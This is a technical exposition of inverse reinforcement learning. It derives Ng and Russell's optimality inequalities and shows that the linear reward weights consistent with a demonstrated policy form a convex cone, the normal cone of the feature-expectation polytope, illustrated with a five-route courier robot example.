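# The cone of linear reward weights under which a demonstrated policy is optimal

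## Linear rewards, feature expectations and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from a record of what it does. The reward function gives a score to each situation the agent can be in, and so describes what the agent is trying to achieve. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer chooses the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

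People usually want to infer a reward because they find it hard to write one. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take highway driving as their example. A driver trades off speed, the distance to the car in front, the nearness of the kerb and of pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reward function needs a weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could state the weights with confidence. Showing somebody how to drive is much easier. A reward also tends to remain useful after changes that make a copied policy useless. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that a small change in the environment's noise can spoil a learned policy but leave the reward function as good as it was.

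The inverse problem has an exact answer when the reward is a weighted sum of features the observer knows and the behaviour is optimal for that reward. The weights that fit the behaviour then form a convex cone, and the shape of the cone determines how much the observer can learn about the weights.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, partly with models of human and animal behaviour in mind. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit him with recognising that the problem is ill-posed, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a single reward function. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised the set of all reward functions under which a given behaviour is optimal. They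 called the large size of this set "degeneracy" and proposed heuristics for choosing one member, favouring rewards that separate the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from its alternatives. Abbeel and Ng introduced an algorithm that does not depend on choosing the right member. It searches for behaviour that does about as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, and they concede that it may never recover that reward.

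### States, actions and policies

Most work on the problem models the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions it can take. When the agent takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In one environment that Abbeel and Ng used to test their algorithm, the states are the cells of a 128-by-128 grid and the actions are attempts to move in one of the four compass directions. An attempt fails 30% of the time, and the agent makes a random move instead.

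A reward function R assigns a number to each state. (It can also assign numbers to pairs of a state and an action, which changes little.) The agent collects a reward at every time step, and a discount factor γ shrinks later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead adds about 0.35 to the total. Discounting keeps the total finite in a process that never stops. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ). A process with a fixed last step has a finite total even without discounting, so it can use γ = 1.

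A policy π is a rule that says which action to take in each state, or with what probability to take each action. Its return is the expected discounted total of reward,

return(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t) ],

where s_t is the state at step t and E averages over everything that chance decides: the starting state, the transitions and any coin-flipping in the policy itself. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher return. Several policies may tie for first place, and then all of them are optimal. Arora and Doshi use a slightly stricter definition, under which an optimal policy must do as well as possible from every state. The two definitions part ways only in states that the policy never reaches from its usual start.

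### Linear rewards and feature expectations

With no further assumption, a reward function on that 128-by-128 grid has 16,384 unknowns, one for each cell. Abbeel and Ng cut the number to 64. They divided the grid into blocks of 16 by 16 cells and let the reward depend only on which block the agent is in. This is an instance of a linear reward:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s).

φ(s) is a list of k numbers, called features, that describe the state s and that the observer can compute. The vector w holds one weight per feature and encodes what the agent values. On the grid, feature i equals 1 inside block i and 0 elsewhere, so w_i is the reward for standing in block i. In driving, a feature might record whether the car has just hit another car. Arora and Doshi describe a helicopter project that learned an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features.

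The reward must be linear in the weights, but Brown and Niekum (2019) note in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the features can be nonlinear functions of the state. For example, a feature could be squared speed, or an indicator that equals 1 when two cars are within ten metres of each other. The choice of features is the more restrictive part of the assumption, because a reward that depends on something they leave out may have no exact expression as w·φ.

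Following a policy produces a stream of features as well as a stream of rewards. The feature expectations of π are the expected discounted totals of that stream, one total per feature:

μ(π) = E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ].

The return of a policy under a linear reward is then the dot product of the weights with these totals, and the proof takes one line:

return(π) = E[ Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t) ] = w·E[ Σ γ^t φ(s_t) ] = w·μ(π).

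The middle step works because the weights are not random and do not change over time, so they can be moved outside the sum and the expectation.

This calculation separates the contribution of the environment and the policy to the return (μ) from that of the agent's preferences (w). If two policies have the same feature expectations, they earn the same return under every possible w, even if they behave differently. Abbeel and Ng's method relies on an approximate version of this result. If the feature expectations of two policies are within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε under every weight vector of length 1 or less. The method therefore doesn't need to identify the expert's true weights, because a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations earns the same return as the expert under any weights.

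Randomising over policies averages their feature expectations. If an agent chooses one policy at the start and follows it throughout, picking π₁ with probability λ and π₂ with probability 1 − λ, its feature expectations are λμ(π₁) + (1 − λ)μ(π₂). This point lies on the line segment between μ(π₁) and μ(π₂). Such mixtures fill in the space between the feature expectations of the deterministic policies, forming a polytope, a solid with flat sides.

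### A courier with five routes

A courier robot leaves its depot and makes a single decision, which of five routes to take. Feature 1 counts parcels delivered and feature 2 counts stretches driven through a park. Every trip ends, so the discount factor γ can be 1. With γ = 1 and no randomness, the feature expectations of each route are its two feature counts.

| Route | Parcels delivered | Stretches through the park | Return under weights (w₁, w₂) |
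|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 3w₁ |
| C | 4 | 2 | 4w₁ + 2w₂ |
| D | 2 | 4 | 2w₁ + 4w₂ |
| E | 2 | 2 | 2w₁ + 2w₂ |

Anyone who knows the weights can find the best route by calculating each route's return. If w = (1, −1), each parcel adds 1 and each stretch of park subtracts 1. Routes A to E then return 0, 3, 2, −2 and 0, so the robot should take B. If w = (1, 2), a stretch of park is worth two parcels, the returns are 0, 3, 8, 10 and 6, and D is best. Choosing between routes at random can't improve on the best single route. For instance, an even chance of B or D has feature expectations (2.5, 2), and under w = (1, −1) its expected return is 0.5, halfway between B's 3 and D's −2.

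### The inverse problem

In the inverse problem, the weights are hidden. The observer knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and features, and sees an optimal policy. The task is to find every weight vector w under which that policy is optimal. In the courier example, the observer has the first three columns of the table and sees the robot take route C.

Other formulations of the inverse problem do not require a complete, optimal policy. Arora and Doshi define it as finding the reward that best explains either a policy or a finite set of recorded trajectories, and Abbeel and Ng assume only that the expert is trying to optimise some reward, perhaps without success. A complete, optimal policy is rarely available in practice, but assuming one rules out scarce data and demonstration errors as sources of any remaining ambiguity.

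The weights remain ambiguous. The observer learns from the robot's choice that C is at least as good as every other route in the table. Each comparison gives an inequality on the weights, but determining their exact values would take equations. (The condition that Ng and Russell derived gives such inequalities for policies with many decisions.) The observer cannot determine the overall scale of the weights. Multiplying w by ten multiplies every return by ten and leaves the ranking of the routes unchanged, so an agent with weights (10, −10) takes route B just as an agent with weights (1, −1) does. No observation can exclude the degenerate answer w = (0, 0) either, because every route then returns zero and C is optimal in a five-way tie. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with first noticing that many reward functions, including the all-zero one, can explain the same behaviour.

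The weights that survive are not scattered about at random. A convex cone is a non-empty set of vectors that contains the sum of any two of its members and also every non-negative multiple of each member. The consistent weights have both properties. Suppose C is optimal under w and also under w′. Then for every other route j,

w·μ(C) ≥ w·μ(j)  and  w′·μ(C) ≥ w′·μ(j),

and adding the two inequalities shows that C is optimal under w + w′ as well. Multiplying either inequality by a non-negative number preserves it, which takes care of the multiples. Nothing in the argument depends on couriers or on there being two features. The set has a name in the literature, the behavioural equivalence class of the policy, which is the term Brown and Niekum use.

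With two features, such a cone can be drawn on a plane whose horizontal axis is the weight on parcels and whose vertical axis is the weight on the park. Each point is one candidate for what the robot values. The cone is the region between two rays from the origin, like a slice of pie that extends forever. Moving outward along a ray changes only the scale of the weights, while turning about the origin changes the rate at which the robot would trade parcels against park. The slice can be as thin as a single ray or as wide as half the plane. It cannot cover three quarters of the plane, because it must contain the sum of any two of its vectors, and two vectors along its edges would have a sum in the missing quarter. With three features, the cone is typically a pyramid with its tip at the origin, flat sides and no base.

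Brown and Niekum drew such a cone for a grid of six white and grey cells, with one weight for each colour. The episode ends when the agent reaches the upper left cell, and the policy they considered goes around the grey cell when it starts from the top right. In their shaded region, both weights are negative, so time spent on either colour is penalised, and the weight on grey is low enough to make the detour worthwhile. Leaving aside the zero vector, which is always in the cone, the policy therefore determines the sign of both weights.

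It is less obvious that the courier's choice settles as much. The weight w₂ is positive if the robot is rewarded for driving through the park and negative if it is penalized. The robot chose route C, which goes through the park twice, over route B, which avoids it, and this suggests that w₂ is positive. But C also delivers one more parcel than B, and the robot passed up D, which goes through the park twice as much as C, so the sign of w₂ is not obvious.

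## From an optimal policy to inequalities on the weights

To learn about the sign of w₂, the observer can compare route C with each of the four routes the robot rejected. Four comparisons are enough because the robot makes a single decision. An agent that acts at every time step has far more alternatives. Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells, with four actions in each cell, has 4^16,384 deterministic policies, a number with nearly ten thousand digits. *Lecture 23* from the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) presents the inverse problem as a comparison of the observed policy with every other policy, which nobody could carry out on a grid of that size.

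Ng and Russell found a much shorter list of comparisons that gives the same answer. For each state and each action the policy doesn't choose there, the observer checks whether the agent could do better by taking that action once and then returning to its policy. The grid has three such actions per cell, so the list has 49,152 entries.

### The condition on rewards

The states are numbered from 1 to n, and R is the column of their rewards. For each action a, P_a is the transition matrix whose row i, written P_a(i), lists the probability of each next state when the agent takes a in state i. The theorem concerns a policy that takes the same action, a1, in every state. This loses no generality, because the observer can renumber the actions in each state (slides from Brown University, 2024). If the policy turns left in one state and right in another, a1 can stand for "left" in the first and "right"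 in the second.

For a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the policy is optimal if and only if

(P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

for every state i and every other action a. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The derivation starts with the value function V, a column whose entry V(i) is the return the policy earns when it starts in state i. That return is the reward in state i plus the discounted value of wherever the agent goes next. This is the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

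V = R + γP_a1 V.

Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γP_a1)V = R, and therefore

V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R.

The inverse exists because γ is less than 1. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) writes it as the series I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, whose terms shrink geometrically. The same holds beyond finite state spaces, and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses this to show that a bounded reward and a fixed policy determine exactly one bounded value function.

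Now suppose the agent takes some action a in state i, just once, and follows its policy from then on. Its return is

Q(i, a) = R(i) + γP_a(i)V.

The policy is optimal exactly when no such deviation increases the value, that is, when Q(i, a1) ≥ Q(i, a) for all i and a. This is Bellman's optimality condition, proved below. R(i) appears on both sides, so cancelling it and dividing by γ leaves (P_a1(i) − P_a(i))V ≥ 0. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* set out this step as a chain of equivalences. Substituting the formula for V gives the theorem.

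The division requires γ > 0. If γ = 0 and the reward depends only on the current state, the choice of action does not affect the return, so every policy is optimal.

The first factor, P_a1(i) − P_a(i), is the change in next-state probabilities when the agent takes a1 instead of a. Its entries sum to zero because each set of probabilities sums to 1. In the second factor, (I − γP_a1)⁻¹, the entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j when the agent starts in i and follows the policy. With γ = 0.9, each row sums to 10. The product of the two factors is a row of n numbers that Komanduru and Honorio call F_ai. It gives the change in each state's expected discounted number of later visits when the agent chooses a1 now instead of a. Multiplying F_ai by R gives the resulting change in expected discounted reward. F_ai depends only on the environment and the policy,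 so the inequality is linear in the unknown rewards.

### Why checking single deviations is enough

The inequalities are easy to accept as necessary. Their sufficiency is more surprising, because two deviations that each lower the return on their own might conceivably raise it when the agent makes both.

Let π′ be any other policy, with transition matrix P′ and value function V′, so that V′ = R + γP′V′. If no single deviation pays, then taking one step with π′ before returning to the original policy doesn't pay either:

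V ≥ R + γP′V.

Subtracting the equation for V′ gives V − V′ ≥ γP′(V − V′). Applying this inequality repeatedly gives V − V′ ≥ γ^t (P′)^t (V − V′) for every t. The right-hand side goes to zero as t grows, so V ≥ V′ in every state, and no policy beats the original.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose that Q(i, b) > Q(i, a1) for some action b in state i, and let π′ take b in state i and a1 everywhere else. Then the first inequality is reversed, giving V ≤ R + γP′V, and is strict in state i. By the same subtraction, V′ is at least V everywhere and greater than V in state i, so the original policy is not optimal.

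A textbook would usually derive sufficiency from a general result, included in the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), that the optimal value functions are the only solutions of Bellman's optimality equations. If no single deviation improves on the policy, V is a solution, so V must be the optimal value function. The direct proof has the advantage of showing that when a combination of deviations beats the policy, such as a detour of three unusual turns, at least one of them must be an improvement by itself in the state where the agent makes it.

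The policy may never visit that state from its usual start, which is why the theorem covers all states. It uses the stricter definition of optimality, so it rules out a reward even if the policy is suboptimal only in states it never visits.

Komanduru and Honorio add that the policy is the only optimal one if all the inequalities are strict. If two actions have identical effects in some state, F_ai is zero there, so the comparison between them can never be strict and gives no information about the reward.

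The theorem also extends to policies that randomise. Brown and Niekum state it with P_π, the policy's own transition matrix, in place of P_a1. Suppose an optimal policy sometimes goes left and sometimes right in a state. Its value there is an average of the two actions' values and must be at least as high as each of them, so the two values must be equal. The observer therefore gets an equation where a deterministic policy would give an inequality.

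### The condition on feature weights

Under a linear reward, R = Φw, where Φ is the matrix with φ(i) as its row i. Substituting this into the theorem gives an inequality on the k weights:

(P_a1(i) − P_a(i)) (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ Φ w ≥ 0.

The matrix (I − γP_a1)⁻¹Φ has a familiar meaning. Its row i is μ(i), the vector of feature expectations when the agent starts in state i and follows the policy. Now let μ(s, b) be the expected discounted feature totals when the agent takes action b in state s and follows the policy afterwards:

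μ(s, b) = φ(s) + γ E[ μ(s′) ],

with s′ drawn from the states to which b can lead. If a is the policy's own action in s, the inequality becomes

w·(μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every state s and every action b.

The derivation divided out the factor γ, but the μ vectors include it again, which does not change the sign. Brown and Niekum state the theorem in this form. In words, the weighted feature total after the policy's action must be at least as high as the total after any other action.

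The observer can compute the μ vectors without knowing w. Policy evaluation means finding the value function of a fixed policy. It is easier than finding an optimal policy because the equations contain no maximum over actions. The observer evaluates the policy k times, each time using a different feature as the reward. The observer can solve the n linear equations directly, or start with a guess for every μ(s), say zero, and repeatedly replace each with φ(s) + γE[μ(s′)], where s′ is the next state under the policy. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls to a hundredth of its initial size in 44 sweeps. Applying the same formula once more, with s′ as the next state after action b, gives μ(s, b). These vectors are also called successor features, and Brown and Niekum note that they can be learned efficiently in continuous state spaces without a model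 of the environment.

Brown and Niekum's six-cell grid shows the calculation on a small scale. From the top right, the detour around the grey cell passes through five white cells, counting the first and the last, so with γ = 0.9 its discounted total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 = 4.0951 for white and 0 for grey. Moving left instead takes the agent through the grey cell and then into the white terminal cell, for totals of 1.81 and 0.9. The difference is (2.2851, −0.9), and dividing by 0.9 gives the constraint

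2.539 w_white − w_grey ≥ 0.

Each of the five non-terminal cells has three other actions, so the theorem gives fifteen inequalities. Only one more of them, w_white ≤ 0, adds a constraint. If the weight on white were positive, the agent would do better by staying on the grid and collecting reward than by ending the episode. The remaining thirteen follow from these two or repeat them.

### What the observer knows about the policy

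*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats three settings, which differ in how much the observer knows about the reward's form and about the policy.

In the simplest case, the state space is finite, the reward is a table with one unknown per state, and the observer knows the entire policy, so all the inequalities are available. Finding a reward that satisfies them is a convex feasibility problem, as described in slides from the University of Toronto. Because the constraints are linear, a standard linear-programming solver can find a solution even with no objective to maximise, but that solution might be R = 0. Ng and Russell therefore gave the solver an objective based on heuristics such as a large margin between the policy's action and the next best.

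The second setting keeps the assumption that the observer knows the whole policy, but the state space may be infinite, and the reward is linear in known features. A table of rewards is now out of the question, while the number of weights stays at k. The algebra hardly changes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021) works it out for rewards that are sums, possibly infinite, of basis functions φ with weights α. Under the policy that always takes a1, the value of state s is

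V(s) = α·(φ(s) + γTφ(s) + γ²T²φ(s) + …),

where the matrix T turns the basis-function values of the current state into their expected values one step later. The series has the same shape as the one for (I − γP_a1)⁻¹, with T in the role of the transition matrix. The trouble is that infinitely many states give infinitely many inequalities. In practice the observer checks a finite sample of states. Leaving out constraints can only add to the set of weights that pass, so a sample gives a set at least as large as the true one.

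Ng and Russell considered the third setting more realistic. The observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories, not the policy that produced them, and so cannot tell what the agent would have done in states missing from the recordings. Their algorithm therefore compares whole policies from the starting state. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), the observer first estimates the values of the demonstrated policy and a randomly generated alternative by averaging over trajectories. A linear program then finds the weights that maximise the demonstrated policy's estimated advantage over the alternatives found so far. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm computes the best policy under those weights, which is added to the alternatives, and the process repeats. The observer must be able to run the alternative policies, for instance in a simulator.

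Comparing the demonstrated policy π with another policy π_j gives one inequality on the weights, w·(μ(π) − μ(π_j)) ≥ 0, where μ denotes a policy's feature expectations. If these are exact, π can be optimal only for weights that satisfy every such inequality. The list of policies compared is usually incomplete, though, so weights that satisfy all the listed inequalities may still make an unlisted policy better than π. If the feature expectations are estimated from a few trajectories, an inequality can also be slightly wrong and exclude the true weights.

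### The solutions form a closed convex cone

For a fully known policy in a finite environment, collect the difference vectors μ(s, a) − μ(s, b) as the rows of a matrix D. The consistent weights are then the set

K = { w : Dw ≥ 0 },

where the inequality applies to every entry. K is a convex cone for the same reason as the courier's consistent weights: if Dw ≥ 0 and Dw′ ≥ 0, then D(w + w′) ≥ 0, and D(cw) ≥ 0 for every c ≥ 0, with c = 0 giving the origin. Points on the segment between w and w′ are sums of non-negative multiples of the two, so they are in K as well.

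K is also closed, so it includes its boundary. If a sequence of vectors in K converges to w, each entry of Dw is a limit of non-negative numbers and is therefore non-negative. On the boundary, at least one non-trivial inequality holds with equality, and the policy's action ties with another. If the definition required the demonstrated policy to be the only optimal one, the inequalities would be strict and the set would exclude its boundary points, such as the origin.

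Each non-zero row of D restricts the weights to one side of a plane through the origin, and K is the set of weights that satisfy all these restrictions. K has flat sides because D has finitely many rows. With infinitely many states, K is still a closed convex cone, because the proof works for any number of inequalities, but its surface may be curved, like that of an ice-cream cone.

### The courier's cone

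For the courier robot, each route is an action at the depot, and the route's μ vector is its pair of feature counts. Subtracting the counts of each other route from route C's (4, 2) gives four inequalities on the weights.

| C compared with | Difference in counts | Inequality |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 4w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0 |
| B | (1, 2) | w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0 |
| D | (2, −2) | w₁ ≥ w₂ |
| E | (2, 0) | w₁ ≥ 0 |

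The comparisons with B and D imply the other two. Adding w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0 to twice w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0 gives 3w₁ ≥ 0, which is E's inequality. Adding 3w₁ ≥ 0 to w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0 then gives A's. So the cone is the set of weights with

w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0 and w₁ ≥ w₂.

Its edges are the rays on which one of these holds with equality and the other still holds. Setting w₁ = −2w₂ gives the ray through (2, −1), where B and C both return 6. Setting w₁ = w₂ gives the ray through (1, 1), where C and D both return 6. Every vector in the cone is a combination of the two with non-negative coefficients:

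(w₁, w₂) = ((w₁ − w₂)/3)·(2, −1) + ((w₁ + 2w₂)/3)·(1, 1).

The coefficients are the left-hand sides of the two inequalities, up to a factor of 3, so they are non-negative exactly when the inequalities hold.

Both edges lie to the right of the vertical axis, so every consistent weight vector except zero has w₁ > 0, and the observer can conclude that the robot values parcels. The sign of w₂ remains open. Route C is optimal under (3, −1), where the robot dislikes the park and C returns 10, against 9 for B, the next best. It is also optimal under (3, 1), where the robot likes the park and C returns 14, against 10 for D. The choice of C over B shows that a stretch of park reduces the return by at most half the value of a parcel, and the choice of C over D shows that it adds at most the value of one parcel.

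## The cone as a normal cone of the feature-expectation polytope

In the courier example, two of the four comparisons determined the whole cone. In Brown and Niekum's grid, two of the fifteen did. A drawing makes the reason visible. Plot each route as a point, with parcels on the horizontal axis and stretches of park on the vertical axis:

```
park
  4 |       D
  3 |
  2 |       E       C
  1 |
  0 A-----------B------
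    0   1   2   3   4   parcels
```

A, B, C and D are the corners of a four-sided polygon, and E lies inside it. A robot that takes D half the time, B a third of the time and A the rest of the time averages two parcels and two stretches of park, the same as E.

The weights (w₁, w₂) are an arrow in the same plane, and a route's return is higher the further the route lies in the arrow's direction. Route C is optimal if no other point of the polygon lies further in that direction. We only need to compare C with B and D, the corners next to it. Because the polygon is convex, if neither has a higher return than C, no other point does.

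The same picture holds in an environment with many states, but the polygon becomes a polytope in more dimensions. To construct it, we first count how often the agent takes each action in each state.

### Occupancy measures and the flow equations

The occupancy measure of a policy gives, for each state and action, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes that action in that state:

d(s, a) = Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a).

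Many papers multiply the entries by 1 − γ so that they sum to 1, which changes no comparison between policies. The feature expectations are a linear function of these numbers,

μ(π) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s),

where the sum runs over all states and actions.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy, because an agent can only act in a state it has reached. Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in s. For every state s′, the entries must satisfy

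Σ_a d(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ_{s,a} T(s′ | s, a) d(s, a).

The left side is the discounted visits to s′, and the right side is the visits that begin there plus the discounted arrivals from the previous step. There is one such flow equation for each state, and every policy satisfies them all, including policies that depend on history or randomize at the start.

Conversely, every non-negative solution d is the occupancy measure of some policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define this policy as the one that takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) / Σ_b d(s, b). If the denominator is zero, the agent never visits the state, and the policy can take any action there. To check that this policy works, let x(s) = Σ_a d(s, a). The flow equations become x = p₀ + γP_πᵀx, where P_π is the policy's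 transition matrix. This system has exactly one solution because γ < 1, and the policy's expected discounted state visits solve it, so they equal x.

The set of occupancy measures is therefore defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities. It is also bounded, so it is a polytope. Each occupancy measure has |S||A| coordinates and satisfies |S| equations, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that the polytope has dimension |S|(|A| − 1) if some policy that gives every action a positive probability visits every state.

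The feature-expectation polytope is the image of the occupancy polytope under the linear map from d to μ, so it is also a polytope. The courier has one state and five actions, so the only flow equation is that the five probabilities sum to 1. The occupancy polytope is therefore a four-dimensional simplex, the analogue of a tetrahedron, with one corner for each route. The linear map sends this simplex to the plane, where four of its corners remain corners of the image and the fifth, E, lies inside.

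All this assumes that the agent can see which state it is in, but Müller and Montúfar mainly study agents that cannot. A memoryless agent that cannot tell two states apart must use the same action probabilities in both, which adds polynomial equations to the linear ones. With two states, two actions and no observations, the achievable occupancy measures form a curve inside a flat quadrilateral.

### Deterministic policies supply the corners

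A vertex, or corner, of a polytope is a point that does not lie strictly between two other points of the polytope. The vertices of the occupancy polytope are exactly the occupancy measures of deterministic policies. Müller and Montúfar trace this result to Derman (1970), and *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a short proof.

Suppose a deterministic policy's occupancy measure d is a mixture of two occupancy measures, d₁ and d₂. Since all entries are non-negative, d₁ and d₂ must be zero wherever d is zero. Policies with these occupancy measures therefore take the same action as the deterministic policy in every state it visits. They also have the same initial state distribution, so they visit every state equally often, and d₁ and d₂ both equal d.

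Conversely, every vertex of a polytope is the unique maximiser of some linear function, and here a linear function of d is the return under some reward for state-action pairs. Every such reward has a deterministic optimal policy, and the d of that policy must be the vertex because no other point attains the maximum. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the correspondence also holds when the agent maximises its long-run average reward per step.

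Only half of the result holds for the feature-expectation polytope. Each vertex comes from a deterministic policy, but a deterministic policy's feature expectations may not be a vertex, as with route E. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove the first claim for multi-objective problems in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, where the vector of objectives plays the role of the features.

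### Optimal policies and normal cones

The normal cone at a point μ of a polytope M is the set

N(μ) = { w : w·μ ≥ w·μ′ for every μ′ in M }.

Every point μ′ in the feature-expectation polytope belongs to some policy, and w·μ′ is that policy's return. So the weights w under which a demonstrated policy π is optimal are exactly those in the normal cone at μ(π). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the feasible rewards of an optimal demonstrator in the same way before turning to imperfect demonstrators.

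So far the theorem only restates the definition of optimality. It becomes more useful with an explicit list of the cone's members, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derive for rewards r(s, a) on state-action pairs. A policy with occupancy measure d is optimal exactly for the rewards of the form

r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − c(s, a).

Here v is any function of the state, and s′ is the state that follows s and a. The penalties c(s, a) are non-negative, and they are zero wherever d(s, a) > 0, which means on every state-action pair the policy uses.

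The demonstrated policy is optimal for each of these rewards. If we multiply v(s) − γE[v(s′)] by any policy's occupancy measure and sum over states and actions, the flow equations cancel everything except the starting-state term Σ p₀(s)v(s), which is the same for all policies. Each policy's return is therefore this constant minus its expected discounted penalties. The demonstrated policy incurs none, so no policy has a higher return. Conversely, suppose the demonstrated policy is optimal for r. Let v be the optimal value function of r, and let c(s, a) be the loss from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Rearranging the definition of c gives the formula, and an optimal policy never takes an action with positive loss in a state it visits.

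The part v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is called potential shaping. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) describe rewards of this form as a subspace perpendicular to the occupancy polytope, so adding one of them leaves the difference in return between any two policies unchanged.

A weight vector w is in the cone of consistent weights exactly when the reward w·φ(s) has the form above. The cone of weights therefore corresponds to the intersection of the cone of all consistent rewards with the subspace of rewards that the features can express.

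### Corners, edges and the interior

The dimension of the normal cone depends on where μ lies in the polytope. A face is the set of points that maximise some linear function, so it can be a vertex, an edge, a flat side or the entire polytope. If μ lies in the relative interior of a j-dimensional face (on the face but not on its boundary), the normal cone has dimension k − j, where k is the number of weights. Any weights that make μ optimal must give every point of the face the same value as μ. This imposes j independent linear equations on the weights (one for an edge, two for a two-dimensional face).

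At a vertex there are no such equations, and the cone has full dimension. Route C is at a vertex, so its cone is a two-dimensional slice of the plane. If the robot instead tosses a fair coin between B and C, its feature expectations are (3.5, 1), the midpoint of the side BC, and the only consistent weights are the non-negative multiples of (2, −1). The observer can then infer that avoiding one stretch of park is worth exactly half a parcel to the robot. Route E is inside the polygon, so it is optimal only when w = (0, 0).

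When a policy's feature expectations lie in the relative interior of the polytope, its cone is the lineality space, the set of weights under which every policy earns the same return. Every normal cone of the polytope contains this space. In the courier example it is the origin, because the polygon spans both feature dimensions. For unrestricted rewards on state-action pairs, it is the subspace of potential shaping if every state is reachable. A policy that gives every action positive probability in every state is then optimal only for rewards in that subspace, under which every policy is optimal.

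People vary their behaviour, and it would be odd to conclude from this that they value nothing. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) also cover agents that receive a bonus for randomness. They calculate that, with an entropy bonus, an agent choosing once between rewards of 0 and 2 takes the better action 88% of the time. The gap between the two rewards can then be calculated from the action frequencies. The rewards consistent with those frequencies form a line that does not pass through the origin, rather than the cone that arises without the bonus.

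An agent may also randomise because of a rule that the observer doesn't know about. Suppose the dispatcher limits the robot to an average of one stretch of park per trip, and the robot's reward depends only on parcels, so w = (1, 0). Without the limit, it would take C every time. Under the rule, the best it can do is toss the coin between B and C, for an average of 3.5 parcels. An observer who doesn't know the rule would infer the weights (2, −1) and wrongly conclude that the robot is penalised for crossing the park. If the observer knows the rule, the polygon is cut off at a height of 1, and (3.5, 1) is a corner. The normal cone there runs from (2, −1) to (0, 1) and contains the true weights. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in general, each limit the agent has reached adds a direction to the cone.

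In a finite environment, the feature expectations always form a polytope with corners, and the cone of consistent weights can be wide only at a corner. Some proofs in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) instead assume a smooth boundary, where an optimal policy would determine the weights up to scale.

### The cones tile the space of weights

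For any weight vector w, the return w·μ reaches its maximum over the polytope at some vertex, so w lies in that vertex's normal cone. The normal cones of the vertices therefore cover the entire weight space.

The cones of two different vertices overlap only on their boundaries. Suppose w were in the interior of the cone of vertex μ₁ and also in the cone of another vertex μ₂. Both vertices would then have the same return under w. Adding any small positive multiple of μ₂ − μ₁ to w would make the return of μ₂ strictly higher, so the new weights would lie outside the cone of μ₁. This contradicts the assumption that w is in the interior, because all weights close enough to an interior point are also in the cone.

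The courier's plane of weights has four tiles. Going anticlockwise:

| Route | Angle of the polygon at this corner | Edges of the normal cone | Span of the normal cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63.4° | (−2, 1) and (0, −1) | 116.6° |
| B | 116.6° | (0, −1) and (2, −1) | 63.4° |
| C | 108.4° | (2, −1) and (1, 1) | 71.6° |
| D | 71.6° | (1, 1) and (−2, 1) | 108.4° |

The cones' spans add up to 360°. The two angles in each row add up to 180°, because each edge of a cone is perpendicular to one of the sides that meet at the corner. At C, for example, the polygon takes up 108.4° of the full turn around the corner, and the two right angles between the polygon and the cone take up 180°, which leaves 71.6° for the cone. Sharper corners therefore have wider cones. Route A, on which the robot delivers nothing and avoids the park, is at the sharpest corner, so it is compatible with the widest range of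 weights.

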